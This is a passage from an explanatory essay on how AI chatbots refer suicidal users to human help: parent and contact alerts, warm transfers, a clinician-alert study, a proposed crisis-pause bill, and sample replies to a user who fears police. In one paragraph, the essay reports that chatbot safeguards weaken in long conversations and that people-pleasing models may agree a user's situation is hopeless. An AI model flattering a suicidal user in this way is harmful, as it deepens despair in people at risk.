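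Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubts that a chatbot can persuade people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. They often believe they are a burden, and a clinician is trained to help them work out whom to trust. Even so, she sees Trusted Contact as another chance for human support. It seems most likely to help people who already have someone to name, while the most isolated people will still need another option.

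For teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's, OpenAI can instead alert the parent when there are signs of acute distress. The argument for this is that parents often have no other way of knowing. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 19.2% of young people had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63.3% of those hadn't told anyone.

Some teenagers may have chosen a chatbot because their parents wouldn't find out. Dobias and colleagues note that teenagers often fear that a caregiver will be involved without their consent. A teenager who expects the chatbot to alert a parent can use an account that isn't linked to the parent's, or leave out the most serious part. Then the parent doesn't learn how bad things are, and the chatbot responds without that information. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many alerts it sends to parents or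 what happens afterwards, so it isn't clear how often teenagers do this.

### Connecting the user to a person

With a warm transfer, the user wouldn't have to make contact alone, which is the step at which most people drop out. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm transfers worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. But a clinician made those transfers, and a crisis line would have to agree to accept transfers from a chatbot.

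The large companies have so far made it easier to contact a crisis line, but they don't introduce the user to the counselor. In April 2026, Google's *An update on our mental health work* announced a "one-touch" connection in Gemini. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Google is putting a crisis hotline inside its Gemini AI chatbot* that users can call, text, chat or visit the line's website, and that the card stays on the screen as the conversation continues. ChatGPT has one-click links too, but OpenAI doesn't pass conversations to crisis lines. This protects privacy, but someone who has just spent an hour explaining what happened must start again. A chatbot could solve this by writing a short summary for the user to edit and send, or throw away.

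Google also promised $30 million over three years to help crisis lines around the world expand. That helps with the cost of referrals, but only modestly. The 988 Lifeline receives roughly $64 of federal money per contact. At that rate, $10 million a year would pay for about 156,000 contacts, about as many as 988 gets in a week.

A company can also employ its own clinicians, as Sona's company did. When someone reported suicidal thoughts in a questionnaire or conversation, the system alerted a team of counsellors, and one of them tried to phone that person. Glasner and colleagues tested this with two groups of American adults recruited through online research platforms. Everyone in the second group had at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety.

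| | April 2026 group | July 2026 group |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| People who set off an alert | 81 | 172 |
| Average time to the first attempt at contact | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| People the clinicians reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |
| Already in treatment, among those reached | 18 (72%) | 44 (60%) |
| Used the chatbot again, among those not reached | 48 of 56 (86%) | 55 of 99 (56%) |

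A professional who phones the user may not reach them. Clinicians began calling within minutes, but most people didn't answer, and some may have been avoiding the calls.

Text messages seem to have helped. The clinicians added them in July, and 28 of the July group's 98 successful contacts came by text. Email did very little. Of the 56 people in the April group who got crisis resources by email after missing the call, two replied.

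The most useful finding may be in the last row of the table, which shows that most of the people clinicians couldn't reach were still talking to the chatbot. In the July group, those who returned had a median of five more conversations. The chatbot could have asked whether they had seen the missed call, what had put them off, and when would be a better time. Glasner and colleagues suggest that future studies try prompts from the chatbot.

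The service produced 16 safety plans in the July group. Seven people interviewed about the alerts were generally positive. Several were surprised that a human had called, including some who remembered reading that one might. One suggested explaining the possibility of a call on a separate page at sign-up, rather than in a line buried in the terms of service.

It also led to one visit from the police. A participant described concrete suicidal plans by text but declined to make a safety plan, and the clinician couldn't reach the participant's emergency contact. The clinician asked the county's crisis service for a welfare check, and the service sent local police. The participant denied intending suicide, and nobody took them to hospital. Like a crisis line, a private clinician network can therefore frighten users because it may lead to a police visit.

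Running such a network for a popular chatbot would take a lot of people. In the July group, conversations alone set off 50 alerts in 30 days among 650 users. At that rate, a million similar users would produce about 77,000 alerts a month. Typical ChatGPT users have fewer symptoms than this group, so their rate would be lower, but there are hundreds of millions of them. Clinicians would also have to be available at all hours, including weekends. Sona's clinicians worked around the clock only on weekdays, and eight of the 50 alerts came at the weekend.

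Another approach is to put the detector in a service where people are already on duty. Supportiv, a digital peer-support company, pairs AI detection of suicidal thoughts with humans who respond in real time. Its staff wrote the study of the system, *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026), so an independent test would be worthwhile before other companies copy it.

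### The case against replacing referral

If chatbots become good at calming people, developers might be tempted to leave out the referral. One objection is that users could come to depend on a chatbot and stop turning to people. *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (Heo, McBride and colleagues, 2026) asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety where they would look for help if they had suicidal thoughts.

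Participants were less likely to choose a chatbot than to turn to friends and family or professionals. Their willingness to use a chatbot was unrelated to their willingness to turn to either group, but it was associated with using anonymous online sources. After the researchers adjusted for participants' general willingness to seek help, those more inclined to use a chatbot were less inclined to turn to friends but more inclined to turn to a partner.

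This is weak evidence that chatbots replace people. If they generally did, the people keenest on chatbots should have been less willing to seek help from any human source, but they were less willing only with friends. With 58 participants and several sources tested, that link could be due to chance, and the study measured intentions at one time rather than what people did. The results also don't support the idea that people who confide in a chatbot are already on their way to human help. A chatbot meant to lead people to human help has to actively encourage them to seek it, and a referral is the obvious way to start.

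Other surveys suggest that people often use chatbots alongside professional care. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 27.7% of young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health had used a chatbot for advice, compared with 19.2% overall. People who are more unwell probably use more of both kinds of help, so this doesn't show that chatbots lead people to doctors.

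Saltz and Leibowicz report that safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, and that a chatbot's memory can deepen a pseudo-relationship or carry harmful ideas from one conversation to the next. Models trained to please may also agree with a user that things are hopeless, whereas a good therapist accepts the user's pain but questions that conclusion. Someone might rely on a chatbot most under these conditions, so a developer can't assume that a model that handles the first disclosure well will still be safe weeks later.

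One proposed remedy is a forced break. A Californian bill, AB 1988, would require operators of companion chatbots to impose a "crisis interruption pause" after two credible expressions of crisis within 72 hours and direct the user to 988, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services sponsors the bill, and the board's staff recommended supporting it in April 2026. A pause would have the main fault of a hard stop, because it would interrupt conversations that were keeping someone safe as well as those that had gone wrong.

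The most basic objection is still that a chatbot can't act in an emergency. If the user closes the app, the chatbot can do nothing more, whereas a counsellor who loses a caller can sometimes send help. This is a reason to keep a human service within easy reach of anyone who may be in immediate danger, however good chatbots become at conversation.

### One refusal and three replies

An American user might tell a chatbot that she is having suicidal thoughts. If it refers her to the 988 crisis line, she might answer that she won't call because she's afraid it will send the police.

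The chatbot could repeat the number. She would still have it in front of her if she changed her mind, but the reply would ignore the reason she gave. If this happens several times, she may decide there's no point in explaining herself.

The chatbot could also accept her answer and keep talking. She might feel relieved, and the conversation might calm her. But her fear would be just as strong the next time she needed help, and the chatbot wouldn't know whether she was in danger that night.

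A better reply would ask about both, for example, "That worry makes sense. Has it happened to you, or is it something you've heard about? And are you thinking of acting on these thoughts tonight?"

If she has only heard of counsellors sending emergency services without the caller's agreement, the chatbot can tell her that this happened in about one in 120 calls between late 2019 and 2023. It should add that this is much more common when the counsellor thinks someone is about to attempt suicide, and that it can't promise this won't happen to her. She doesn't have to give her name, and she can text instead of calling or begin by asking when the counsellor would send someone.

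This honesty may teach her to hide how much danger she's in, as one of the people Leigh and colleagues interviewed does. But if the chatbot promised that the police wouldn't come and they did, she might never trust a referral again. The two trials of answering people's worries had conflicting results on whether it gets more of them to make contact, so developers should test this reply rather than assume it works.

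If the police have come to a user's door before, statistics probably won't help. The chatbot could ask who felt safe to talk to last time, then help her write to that person or to a therapist she already sees. If she is trans, it could mention Trans Lifeline, whose phone line doesn't call emergency services without the caller's consent. It can work on a safety plan with her while she waits for a reply, and ask about the crisis line again if none comes.

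If she says she has already hurt herself or is about to, the chatbot should tell her plainly that she needs emergency help now, even though that is what she feared.
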